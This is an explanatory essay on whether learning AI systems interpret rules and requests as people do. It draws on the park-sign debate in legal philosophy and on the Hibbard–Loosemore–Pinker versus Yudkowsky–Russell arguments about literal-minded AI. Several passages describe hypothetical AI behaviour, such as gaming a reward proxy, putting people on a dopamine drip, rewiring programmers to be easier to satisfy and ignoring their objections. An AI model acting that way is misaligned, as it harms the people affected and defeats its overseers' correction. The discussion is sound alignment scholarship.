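# Whether AI systems that learn from human material interpret it as people do, and when that can be relied on

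## What it means to interpret human material, and how a machine learns to

Interpreting a rule means deciding which cases it covers. A stock example in the philosophy of law is a sign at a park gate that reads "No vehicles in the park". Suppose a man arrives in his car, a six-year-old arrives on a small bicycle, and an ambulance comes for a jogger who has collapsed. Nearly everyone would turn back the car and let the ambulance through, and most people would let the child in, although an ambulance is certainly a vehicle and a bicycle arguably is. AI systems that learn from human text, speech and images face the same kind of decision whenever someone gives them a loosely worded request. Do they decide as people would, and when can we rely on that?

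Nothing on the sign distinguishes the three arrivals. Visitors do that themselves, from their sense of what the sign is for and what is usually allowed in parks. How much readers must supply in this way is an old dispute. The example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), an Oxford professor's defence of the view that what the law is and what it ought to be are separate matters. Hart thought that a word like "vehicle" needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate by rules at all, and that the car falls within this core. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are debatable cases, which he called the "penumbra". He argued that logic cannot settle these, because facts do not come already classified. Someone has to take responsibility for a decision, and a sound one rests on some idea of what the rule ought to be.

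In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) argued that people rely on the sign's purpose even when they turn away a car. They do so without hesitating because a noisy car defeats either purpose the sign could plausibly have, quiet or the safety of pedestrians. He asked what Hart would do with a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. An ambulance raises a similar problem, since it is a core case of "vehicle" if anything with an engine is. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and another has brought a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller plainly thought that a judge could fine the man who was awake and free the one who was asleep without being disloyal to the law.

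Purpose is a weaker guide to the child's bicycle, which is quiet and only slightly dangerous. Custom matters more there, and it varies from park to park. Prospect Park's *Park Drive Rules + Safety* requires cyclists aged 14 or over to walk their bikes on the Brooklyn park's pedestrian paths. The bicycle clause in the City of Boston's *Parks rules and regulations* has no exception for children. The Boston rules also ban any vehicle "except a wheelchair, baby carriage or other like vehicle", which leaves readers to judge what counts as similar. A municipal park code on eCode360, a website that hosts local laws, explicitly exempts ambulances, along with fire and police vehicles. Few visitors read such clauses, but presumably most act in line with them.

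People go by a rule's wording as well as its purpose, though. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested the dispute in four studies. In one, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run about barking, and then judged cases such as a silent dog in a handbag that looks like a teddy bear, a stuffed dog, and a dog in a convincing pig costume. Across the studies, both wording and purpose swayed people's verdicts, and wording counted for more. Moral considerations weighed more heavily when the set-up encouraged a spontaneous answer, and people kept closer to the text when it encouraged analysis. The volunteers in the dog study had an easier task than park visitors, because the experimenters told them the owner's purpose. Even so, the result makes it harder to say what reading a rule "as people do" means,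 because people's own readings shift with their frame of mind.

### Interpretation as a function

The park rule now appears in computing as well as law. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a paper on research into language about language, uses it to explain to computer scientists how judges look for the ordinary meaning of a text.

A sign like this is unstructured information, meaning human material with no fixed format or explicit rules, such as conversation, stories, images or a loosely worded request. The charter of *Unstructured Information Management Architecture (UIMA) TC*, a technical committee at the industry standards body OASIS, similarly defines the term as whatever people author for other people to understand, without encoding it for machines. In a company database, by contrast, the heading above each column fixes how to read every entry below it. A letter or a voice message has no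 such headings, so the reader or listener has to rely on what they already know to interpret it.

An interpretation is a way of deciding, for each case, whether a word, rule or request covers it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, whose larger aim is a formal comparison of human and model interpretations, write it as a function:

f: X → {0, 1}

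X is the set of all relevant cases, each a string of text. The function gives 1 if a case falls under the concept and 0 if it does not. For the park, 1 means that the sign bans the thing in question. Most people's function gives 1 for the car and 0 for the child's bicycle and the ambulance. A literal-minded system, which follows the wording of a goal and ignores what the speaker evidently meant, gives 1 for all three. Three cases already allow 2³ = 8 different functions, and a real park has no fixed list of cases.

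Because the definition concerns only verdicts, one can compare a person with a machine case by case without settling what, if anything, the machine understands. The definition does simplify, since a yes or no leaves out how confident the judge is. Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that each concept has a single correct interpretation, which suits one of their examples, the haiku, better than it suits the park sign. On a borderline case, where familiar examples of a concept give no clear verdict, people disagree, and there may be no correct answer to match. The best standard for a park sign is probably what most people would decide, together with how many of them would.

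### From written rules to learned ones

One way to give a machine an interpretation is to write the function out by hand. A programmer might start with "anything on wheels stays out", notice that this bans prams, exempt whatever has no engine, notice that electric wheelchairs are still banned, and then have to deal with ambulances and the memorial truck. The Boston drafters could stop at "other like vehicle" because people read their rule, but a program needs somebody to specify what makes two vehicles alike, which is the judgement the programmer was trying to write down.

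The alternative to stating rules is to supply examples. In the simplest case, people label a large number of cases, the machine guesses each label, and a training procedure adjusts the machine's internal numbers to shrink the gap between guess and label. With language, even the labels are unnecessary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), a textbook, traces the idea to the linguist J. R. Firth, who held in 1957 that one knows a word by the company it keeps. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a machine that tracks neighbouring words can place the two close together without a definition of either. The textbook also lists things that no dictionary supplies, such as sarcasm, subtext and words like "thingy", whose meaning depends entirely on the situation. If these leave traces in the surrounding text, a machine could learn them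 too, and some writers conclude that learning systems will not take people too literally.

A language model is a neural network, a very large function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. It could learn human ways of reading at every stage, in a different way at each.

Developers begin by collecting text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), from websites, books, encyclopedias and computer code, and then filter it. This text already contains people's interpretations of rules, in court reports, novels and letters to newspapers about overly strict park wardens. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that automatic filters can remove legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. An interpretation common mainly among people who write in those dialects would then have less influence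 on the rest of training.

Next comes pretraining. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the training procedure compares this with the token that actually came next and nudges the parameters. Over the whole collection, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token in position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. A token contributes 0 when the network gave it probability 1, and a large negative number when the network gave it a probability near 0. Nobody labels the text or explains to the network what a park is for. But a story in which a warden spots an ambulance at the gate is easier to continue if the network's parameters reflect what wardens do at such moments, so training the network to predict text also indirectly trains it to track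 how people read rules. The collection includes text by pedants and satirists too, and predicting it well counts just as much.

This training produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model might simply add the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Instruction training teaches it to respond to requests instead. Developers pair many requests with good replies and apply the same next-token training, normally to the replies alone. Each reply reflects a decision about what the request meant, and another model now often makes that decision. Most of the roughly one million examples used to train Tülu 3, an open model whose training Lambert describes, were generated by systems such as GPT-4o, so human interpretations reached it largely through other models.

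Language models also learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives any reply a single number, and training shifts the language model towards replies with higher numbers. People can mark a reply down for taking a request too literally, so this is perhaps the most direct way for human interpretation to enter training. Lambert cautions that the number is at best a proxy for what people want, so a model can also learn to score well in ways they would not endorse. Developers sometimes have a stronger model do the comparing, and some hold their systems to a list of written principles, which they call a constitution. This brings back hand-written rules, now in ordinary language, which something has to interpret.

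In mathematics and programming, developers can use a cruder reward. Software checks whether the answer is right or the code compiles, and returns plus or minus one. Human interpretation enters only through the people who chose the tasks and wrote the checks, and a reply that passes is rewarded even if it isn't what the asker wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it spent pretraining the underlying model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share of computing has been rising since. If so, a growing part of training involves rather little human interpretation. In some 2026 recipes, the final model is a step further from that interpretation, because developers first train several specialist models, nine of them for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and then train the final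 model to imitate them.

After training, users can still guide a model by putting a few worked cases in the request (the bicycle may come in, the motorbike may not). The model can follow their pattern without any change to its parameters.

### What "interprets as people do" can mean

When someone says that a system interprets things as people do, they may mean any of five things, and each needs its own test.

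1. Does it give the judgements people give? To find out, one puts the same list of cases, from cars to roller skates, to a group of people and to the system. Where the judgements are ratings, researchers often report a correlation. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for no such relation. A high value shows that the system ranks cases much as people do, though it could still rate every item higher than they do and so turn away bicycles that they would let in.

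2. Does it hold those judgements when the wording changes? "Is a bicycle forbidden here?" and "May I bring a bicycle in?" call for one decision about the bicycle. A system that answers yes to both has no settled interpretation for anyone to agree with.

3. Can it apply what it can define? From a person, a good definition of "vehicle" is strong evidence of knowing what to do with a wheelbarrow. Whether it is equally good evidence from a machine is something to check.

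4. Does it extend concepts to new cases as people would? Pavement delivery robots were not on anyone's mind in 1958. A system may agree with people about cars and ambulances, which fill the text it learned from, and part company with them over the robot.

5. Does it act on its reading? Asked about the ambulance, a system may reply that the sign was never meant for it. The same system, in control of the gate and under instructions to keep vehicles out, may leave the gate shut.

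Which of these matters depends on the job. A parks office that wants to sort ten thousand old letters into complaints about vehicles and everything else needs judgements that are close to its own staff's and stay consistent when the instruction is reworded. New kinds of vehicle will be rare in old letters, and a misfiled letter does little harm. If the office wants help drafting a bylaw, it needs to know whether the system can apply the definitions it produces. If the system runs the park gate, high marks on a list of familiar vehicles are weak evidence of how it will treat the first delivery robot, and no evidence of whether it will open the gate for an ambulance after correctly working out that it should.

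## The argument that learning systems will not take people too literally

In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, the psychologist Gary Marcus described an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure. It might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and motivation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, offered a variant in which the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Marcus's computer takes its instruction literally, like the system that would keep the ambulance out of the park, but is much more powerful.

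Bill Hibbard, Richard Loosemore and Steven Pinker have all argued that a machine able to do such a thing would be too intelligent to misunderstand people so badly. Their arguments differ, and some have held up better than others.

### Three routes to the same conclusion

Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected in *Super-intelligent Machines* to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to injure people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and need judges to apply them, and he imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He proposed instead to let fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. People's happiness would reinforce the machine's behaviour,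 and their unhappiness would discourage it. The argument holds only if learning can capture what rules cannot, and if a machine that values what it has correctly learned to recognise will treat people well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, asked whether such a machine would end up covering the galaxy in molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this machine is supposedly intelligent enough to control a galaxy and yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In an email that June, Hibbard added that anyone who could build a super-intelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than human beings are. (Yudkowsky's rejoinder, that even a million labelled pictures may not fix how a machine classifies something unlike all of them, raises a separate problem about learning from examples.)

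In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014), then at Wells College, blamed the scare stories on an old picture of how AI works, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". In such a machine, every internal symbol stands for something definite in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements. A separate part holds the goals, written as the same sort of statements, and a function that scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. The machine then picks the action it expects to yield the highest score.

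Loosemore's alternative is a system that weighs a great many soft constraints at once. A soft constraint is a consideration that counts for or against a conclusion but can be outweighed. Someone who sees a smudged "c_t" in a letter about kittens reads it as "cat" because the letters, the topic and the grammar all favor that reading, though none of them proves it. In Loosemore's design, which he calls swarm relaxation, huge numbers of small elements, most of which mean nothing on their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many of these constraints as they can. Goals would work the same way, so misreading a single sentence could not make the whole system fail.

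From this contrast he argues roughly as follows.

1. The drip scenario needs a machine of the logical kind that treats its own conclusions as final, even when its programmers protest. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
2. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract terms have blurred edges, its knowledge goes out of date, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
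3. No coherent intelligence could hold that knowledge and still act as if it were infallible.
4. So the machine would notice the flaw and redesign itself as a system of soft constraints, if it ever became intelligent enough to matter.

He adds that nobody had built a logical AI with anything like human ability, whereas the number of working swarm-relaxation minds was "approximately seven billion".

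In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that scenarios in which an AI takes people too literally are self-refuting. He says they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. Pinker considers working out what a speaker intends in context and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence itself, so engineers could not forget to include them. His argument does not rely on a theory of AI design.

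### Making people easier to please

Hibbard was probably right about smiley faces, at least as a matter of engineering. But the drip example does not require a recognition error. People on the drip might show every sign of happiness in face, voice and posture, and a perfectly accurate recogniser would classify them as happy.

Six years after his reply, Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction will modify people so that they are easier to satisfy. He regarded the quarrel over smiley faces as moot from then on, since his idea had a real error that Yudkowsky's example had missed. He still had faith in learning as such. That April, in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he had called a MIRI paper "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values".

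Hibbard had already revised the original plan in 2004, so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like and check its verdicts against the agreement of the people around it. This does not remove the error he later admitted, because the machine could alter the people whose agreement is supposed to correct it. His 2012 design is better protected. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, explains that a first-stage machine only learns, without acting, until it has a model of each person's preferences. The machine that acts then uses these models to estimate how much current people would value each possible future. The drip is therefore judged by people who are not yet on it, most of whom would presumably hate it. Hibbard leaves open how current people would value futures in which their own values have changed, which he calls an interesting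 question. The second premise of his 2001 argument fails, because recognizing happiness accurately is not enough to ensure that a machine treats people well. None of this affects the first premise, about learning.

### Does the feared machine contradict itself?

I think one objection to Loosemore's charge of contradiction mostly succeeds, if "contradiction" means a conflict among beliefs. A commenter posting as Furcas raised it in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online thread about a longer version of Loosemore's paper. Furcas said that the people Loosemore criticised do not believe in the Doctrine at all. The machine they imagine listens to the programmers and comes to believe that they regard the drip as a mistake. It carries on because it is programmed to make people happy, and not to want what the programmers want.

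Another participant suggested that "goal infallibility" would be a better name, and gave two versions of the nanny. One has the goal of making people's brain chemistry resemble a set of training data. Arguments about true happiness or human rights cannot show this nanny that it has misread its goal, because they have nothing to do with brain chemistry. The other has the goal of doing whatever its programmers say will make people happy. It can be persuaded that it misunderstood its programmers, and would then behave differently, but no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

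Loosemore replied in the thread that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he had criticised, had readily accepted that the Doctrine was implicit in the AI designs under discussion. Loosemore agreed that certain planning systems would produce the crazy behaviour, but thought them too erratic ever to become dangerous. The longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, makes the same point about the machine's past. It argues that a machine that ignores an overwhelming objection to the drip has probably been ignoring objections since its "childhood", and so could never have become superintelligent.

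This last answer would work against a machine that ignored evidence in general. But the nanny whose goal concerns brain chemistry ignores only evidence that has no bearing on brain chemistry, and it may be excellent at pharmacology, logistics and predicting what its programmers will do next. Loosemore has a better reply. He asks why any goal should be protected from revision. Machines revise their intermediate goals when these conflict with what they know, and he would let the same mass of context correct the top-level goal too. His opponents would say that machines revise an intermediate goal because it serves a higher one, and that no goal is higher than the top-level one. But this assumes that the design has a top-level goal, and Loosemore disputes that it must.

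A similar dispute concerned a safeguard Yudkowsky had suggested, code that checks the machine's goals against the programmers' intentions. He then worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire the programmers. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire them before checking. He says the story makes sense only if efficiency outranks every other instruction, and that designers could simply rank it lower. This seems a fair objection to that story, but designers would still have to say in advance which actions need a check and what counts as an honest answer from the people consulted.

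### How an extreme option outvotes the rest

Soft constraints make a system less literal, but only up to a point. In an invented example, a machine scores each plan on smiles, consent and health, and adds up the three scores.

| Plan | Smiles | Consent | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | 3 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Ordinary help | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Drip, with a higher smile score | 20 | −4 | −2 | 14 |

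A machine that counted only smiles would choose the dopamine drip over ordinary help, by 3 to 2. Once consent and health count as well, ordinary help scores much higher, and nobody had to write a rule against drips. This is the behaviour Loosemore has in mind.

Now suppose that the drip produces rapture instead of mild contentment, and its smile score rises to 20. The drip then wins by 14 to 7, even though the machine still counts both objections, consent and health, in full. The two plans tie at a smile score of 13, and the drip wins at any higher score. The machine has weighed the objections rather than taken anybody literally, but they are "soft", so a high enough smile score can outweigh them.

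A defender would say that the example is unfair, and it partly is. A score of −4 is too mild for forcing all of humanity onto a drip, and a system that had learned from people would presumably score it much lower. A realistic system would also weigh thousands of considerations instead of three, so one wrong score would hardly matter. This reply is good if the errors are independent, but they may well not be, since a learned system gets all its weights from the same data by the same procedure. Search makes the problem worse, because a machine that compares a very large number of plans and chooses the one with the highest total will tend to choose plans whose totals are high only because its scoring overrates them.

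One repair is to cap the scores. If no score can exceed 5, the drip gets at most 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 and loses again. Hibbard's 2012 design does something similar. It keeps the value each person assigns to a future between 0 and 1, and gives extra credit for helping those who are more dissatisfied, which he called a hack. But caps also limit how much a grave wrong can count against a plan. The other obvious repair is to let lack of consent veto a plan. But then the ambulance crew may not treat the unconscious jogger in the park unless somebody writes an exception, and Hibbard wanted to get away from rules of this sort.

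Loosemore's example of seven billion people is also less reassuring than he suggests. People do show that minds of his second kind can be generally intelligent, and very few would put their neighbours on a dopamine drip. But people have always had limited power and other people watching them. Hibbard's 2001 column, the most hopeful of the three pieces, described humans as "xenophobic and genocidal" and warned against giving human minds the powers of a super-intelligence. If he was right, a mind that weighs many considerations at once may still weigh them badly.

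### Are language models the kind of system Loosemore meant?

Today's language models resemble Loosemore's second kind of system much more than his first. Their individual parameters have no clear meaning, and each next token depends on the whole context. A model that reads "Could you make my mother happy on her birthday?" draws on what it has learned about birthdays, mothers, budgets and tact without anyone having listed them. These models have no separate component that holds a goal in logical form, and no function that assigns a number to every state of the world.

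Language models don't fit Loosemore's description exactly. He imagined elements with active machinery inside them, which keep adjusting until they settle, whereas a language model produces each token by a fixed series of calculations. (A model that writes out its reasoning can go back over earlier steps, which is a little closer to settling.) The training is a more important difference. Loosemore wrote that a swarm-relaxation system would not use explicit calculations of utility, or at least that these would play no pivotal part. Developers of language models do use them when a reward model scores each reply, or when code earns plus or minus one for passing or failing its tests. So a procedure that pushes up a single score has partly shaped a system built from soft constraints. People then give that system explicit written goals, such as "get this test to pass". It's hard to say how much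 this makes it resemble the older logical designs, and I don't think Loosemore's argument settles the question, because he compared finished designs and said little about how anyone would train them.

He looks largely right about which kind of AI would succeed. In the longer version of his paper, he admitted that nobody had yet built a general AI using swarm relaxation, but predicted that really intelligent systems would appear once the idea caught on. The systems that did appear are large neural networks, and logic-based systems have not come close to matching them. He also predicted that swarm-relaxation systems would be inherently stable. That prediction is about how they behave, so success at general tasks is not evidence for it.

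### Whether being clever is enough

Pinker's argument has a difficulty that Loosemore's avoids. In the same essay, Pinker reasonably argues that goals are not part of intelligence. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, in reply to people who fear that a clever machine will inevitably crave power. If he is also right that reading a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, it follows only that a clever machine would know that nobody wanted the drip. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on its goals.

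The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He remarks that making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse to drive to addresses divisible by 17.

Pinker answers that nobody would build a machine with only one goal. In a podcast debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he pointed out that even a car is designed for more than speed, since it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He said a machine that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine behaves as we would wish, which removes the problem by definition but leaves open how to build such a machine.

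The word "intelligence" also causes trouble for the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard version relies on "general" intelligence in the premise that superintelligence is coming, but only on "instrumental" intelligence, or skill at achieving given ends, in the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument. Pinker faces a similar choice. If intelligence is instrumental, a clever machine will be good at reading people, because that is useful for almost anything, but it may use the skill for any purpose. If intelligence includes reflecting on whether a goal is worth having, he has a reason to expect the machine to drop the drip, but he has to give up the clean separation between being smart and wanting something.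 Müller and Cannon add that badly designed instrumental AI could do very significant damage without superintelligence.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the designers, and on Pinker's other premise that they would test the machine before trusting it. Russell's counterexample is Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a bug that made some results wrong. Testing a machine that can act anywhere in the world would be far harder. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense, but he still thought the standard horror stories were too silly to count as ordinary engineering warnings. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings. They disagreed partly about whether the horror stories help people heed those warnings.

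One of Pinker's reasons for thinking AI too limited to be dangerous no longer holds. He described each AI system of 2019 as an "idiot savant", with a brittle mastery of the problem it was set up for and little ability to handle others. In the debate he complained that a request for digital music players without a camera brought up players along with discussions of their cameras. A single language model can now handle that request, write software and work through long mathematical proofs without being set up separately for each. That range of abilities is also some evidence for his other claim, that general ability and skill at reading intentions tend to develop together.

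It also weakens one of Russell's arguments. Russell held that a thousand goals amount to a single ranking of possible futures, and that whoever draws up the list of goals will leave things out. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values, although many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. Under fairly general conditions, he said, a powerful optimiser will push whatever the list omits to an extreme if that improves the things on the list. A hand-written list does have this gap. But a language model trained on a great deal of text about skies and about people who dislike change would very likely classify the stripes as a bad idea. Russell's worry then applies only if the system doesn't use that information when choosing a plan, or gives it too little weight.

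## Why examples alone do not settle what a word covers

Hibbard wanted a machine to learn from examples what happiness looks like, and was sure it would never mistake a microscopic smiley for a human face. Yudkowsky answered in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* with two short lists of pictures. In the first, people have labelled three smiles positive, and several frowns and cats, a boat and a car negative. The second has no labels and represents what the machine encounters once it is superintelligent. It contains another smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, some nanofactories (imagined machines that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces.

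Counting only the new smile as a smile agrees with every label in the first list, and so does counting the molecular smileys too. Which extension the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and which is correct depends on what people want the category for. Someone sorting artworks would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky thought the molecular smiley seemed so plainly wrong to Hibbard because Hibbard was already using his own idea of what the machine should do.

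The essay also retells a story about tanks, which Yudkowsky says "might or might not be fact", since he never found an original source. Researchers working for the US Army train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network then correctly sorts all of another 100 photos that they had held back, but the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

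The held-out photos could not expose the mistake because they had the same weather as the training photos. Success on them is evidence only about new cases that arise in the same way. Still, a few pictures of tanks in sunshine would have fixed the problem.

More pictures would not help with Yudkowsky's next case. In it, a machine learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece. It then has to judge whether it is murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose husband and parents fought over this in court. No ancient Greek went on breathing for years in her condition, so the considerations that divided her family had no influence on the labels on the pictures, and no learner, however clever, can recover them from those labels.

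The argument that examples alone do not settle what a word covers is most convincing for labelled pictures. A system trained on text also learns from people's arguments about death, duty and consent, and could extend them to life support much as people had to. But people who knew the same arguments reached opposite conclusions about the Terri Schiavo case, so here too there may be no correct answer for the system to match.

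### Counting the concepts that fit

Labeling some cases does not by itself determine how to label the rest. Suppose a sign at a park gate bans some arrivals, and we describe each arrival by three yes/no features: whether it has wheels, whether it has an engine, and whether it is on emergency duty. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of arrival. Any set of these kinds could be what the sign bans, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If someone labels five of the kinds as banned or allowed, 2³ = 8 concepts still fit the labels. For each unlabeled kind, four of those concepts ban it and four allow it.

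| Arrival | Wheels | Engine | Emergency duty | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | yes | no | banned |
| Ambulance | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Bicycle | yes | no | no | allowed |
| Walker | no | no | no | allowed |
| Paramedic on foot | no | no | yes | allowed |
| Paramedic's bicycle | yes | no | yes | none |
| Snowmobile | no | yes | no | none |
| Rescue helicopter on skids | no | yes | yes | none |

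Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so the five labels reduce the number from 256 to 8. These eight are all the ways of filling in the last three rows. Four of them ban the snowmobile and four allow it, with the same split for the helicopter and the paramedic's bicycle. A learner that considered the eight equally likely would have learned nothing from the five labels about any of the three unseen arrivals. A label for the snowmobile would leave four concepts, still evenly split on the other two arrivals.

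Yudkowsky does the same calculation for pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. There are 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A learner with no preference among these would need a label for every possible image to learn the concept, which would leave it nothing to predict. Learning from labels therefore depends almost entirely on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its examples equally well.

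### What the learner brings

The calculation is right, but it shows only that a learner needs a bias, not that the bias will differ from ours. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the "No Free Lunch" theorems rule out learning without an inductive bias, but that living things and machines often learn well. So whether neural networks interpret examples as people do depends largely on which biases they have.

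A common view is that neural networks prefer simple functions among those that fit the same examples. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), work on untrained networks suggests that a network's design is enough to explain this preference, whatever the training procedure adds. The paper also finds tasks on which the preference hurts performance.

At the park gate, the simplest rule that fits the labels gives the answers most people would give. The rule "no engines, except on emergency duty" fits all five labels. It keeps out the snowmobile and lets in the helicopter and the paramedic's bicycle. The rule "nothing with both wheels and an engine, except on emergency duty" also fits, but it is longer, and it lets in the snowmobile. If the learner's language had a single word, "motorcar", for anything with wheels and an engine, the two rules would be equally short, and the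 learner could no longer use simplicity to choose between them.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. According to the paper, "simplicity" in neural networks is a substantive assumption about which models are good, although the name makes it sound like a neutral principle of method. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses attempts to explain the success of neural networks by such a bias and similarly concludes that identifying the bias can only be a starting point.

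The number game allows a direct comparison between people's biases and those of machines. Players see a few numbers from a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes results in which people who have seen only 16 consider 64 about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that powers of two belong. They still give 24 some chance, since the concept might be even numbers, and give 23 almost none.

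In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of example numbers and asked it about every number from 1 to 100. From a single example, people had generalised both to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a rule with it, such as being multiples of five. The model hardly went beyond the example. They also fitted a statistical model with a setting for how strongly a player prefers rules to ranges of neighbouring numbers. The best-fitting value was 1, the maximum, for o1-mini and 0.9 for people, who also favoured rules but gave some weight to closeness.

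O1-mini is an old model, but newer ones show a similar tendency in at least one case. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 258 psychology experiments that can be run on both people and machines. In one, players saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and only 2 of the 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted 41 in all ten runs, reasoning that every number so far was odd.

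Wu and colleagues chose this example because the disagreement was severe, so it is not typical. "Odd numbers" is a good guess, but the models settled on the first compact rule that fitted, while the players hedged. Across the whole collection, larger models came closer to people's average answers. The best squared correlation with people's answers on text experiments was 0.59, against 0.93 between people.

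### Typical cases and extreme ones

Machines generalize from examples as people do often enough to count against part of Yudkowsky's essay. He compared Hibbard's plan to making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, to show how naive the plan was. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now evaluates positions with a neural network. Image generators produce convincing human faces although nobody gave them a list of what a face must have. Current language models will readily explain that a galaxy full of molecular smileys is not what anyone meant by making people smile. This ability is one source of the later dispute over whether GPT-4 had already learned human values.

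The usual reply is that recognising or producing typical cases differs from searching for the most extreme one. An image generator produces faces that resemble those it learned from. But if you take a network that recognises faces and keep adjusting an image to maximise the network's score, you tend to get a weird pattern that nobody would call a face. The network may be nearly flawless on ordinary photographs, but the search leads away from them to images on which training never corrected it.

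A smile recogniser that is wrong about one in a million randomly drawn pictures can be excellent for sorting photographs but useless as a target for a search. A search through a billion pictures for the highest score will come across about a thousand of its mistakes, and if any of these scores higher than every real smile, the search will return a mistake.

Designers can limit the damage by penalising a search for straying too far from typical examples. For faces this penalty does little harm, since a good face is usually fairly typical. It does more harm when the task is to find a plan that nobody has tried, because a good plan may then look as untypical as a bad one.

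A search guided by a learned judgement can work well, as in chess, where Stockfish plays better because it examines enormous numbers of positions. But Stockfish can look ahead and check its judgement against the rules, and every game ends in an undisputed result. A machine has no comparable way to check whether it has made someone's life better. With language models, answering a single question is closer to producing a typical case, whereas training a model for thousands of steps to raise its score is closer to a search.

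### What models infer from narrow training

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning is useful for studying the gap between examples and concept, because researchers can choose examples that fit a narrow lesson and a broad one equally well, then see which one the model learns.

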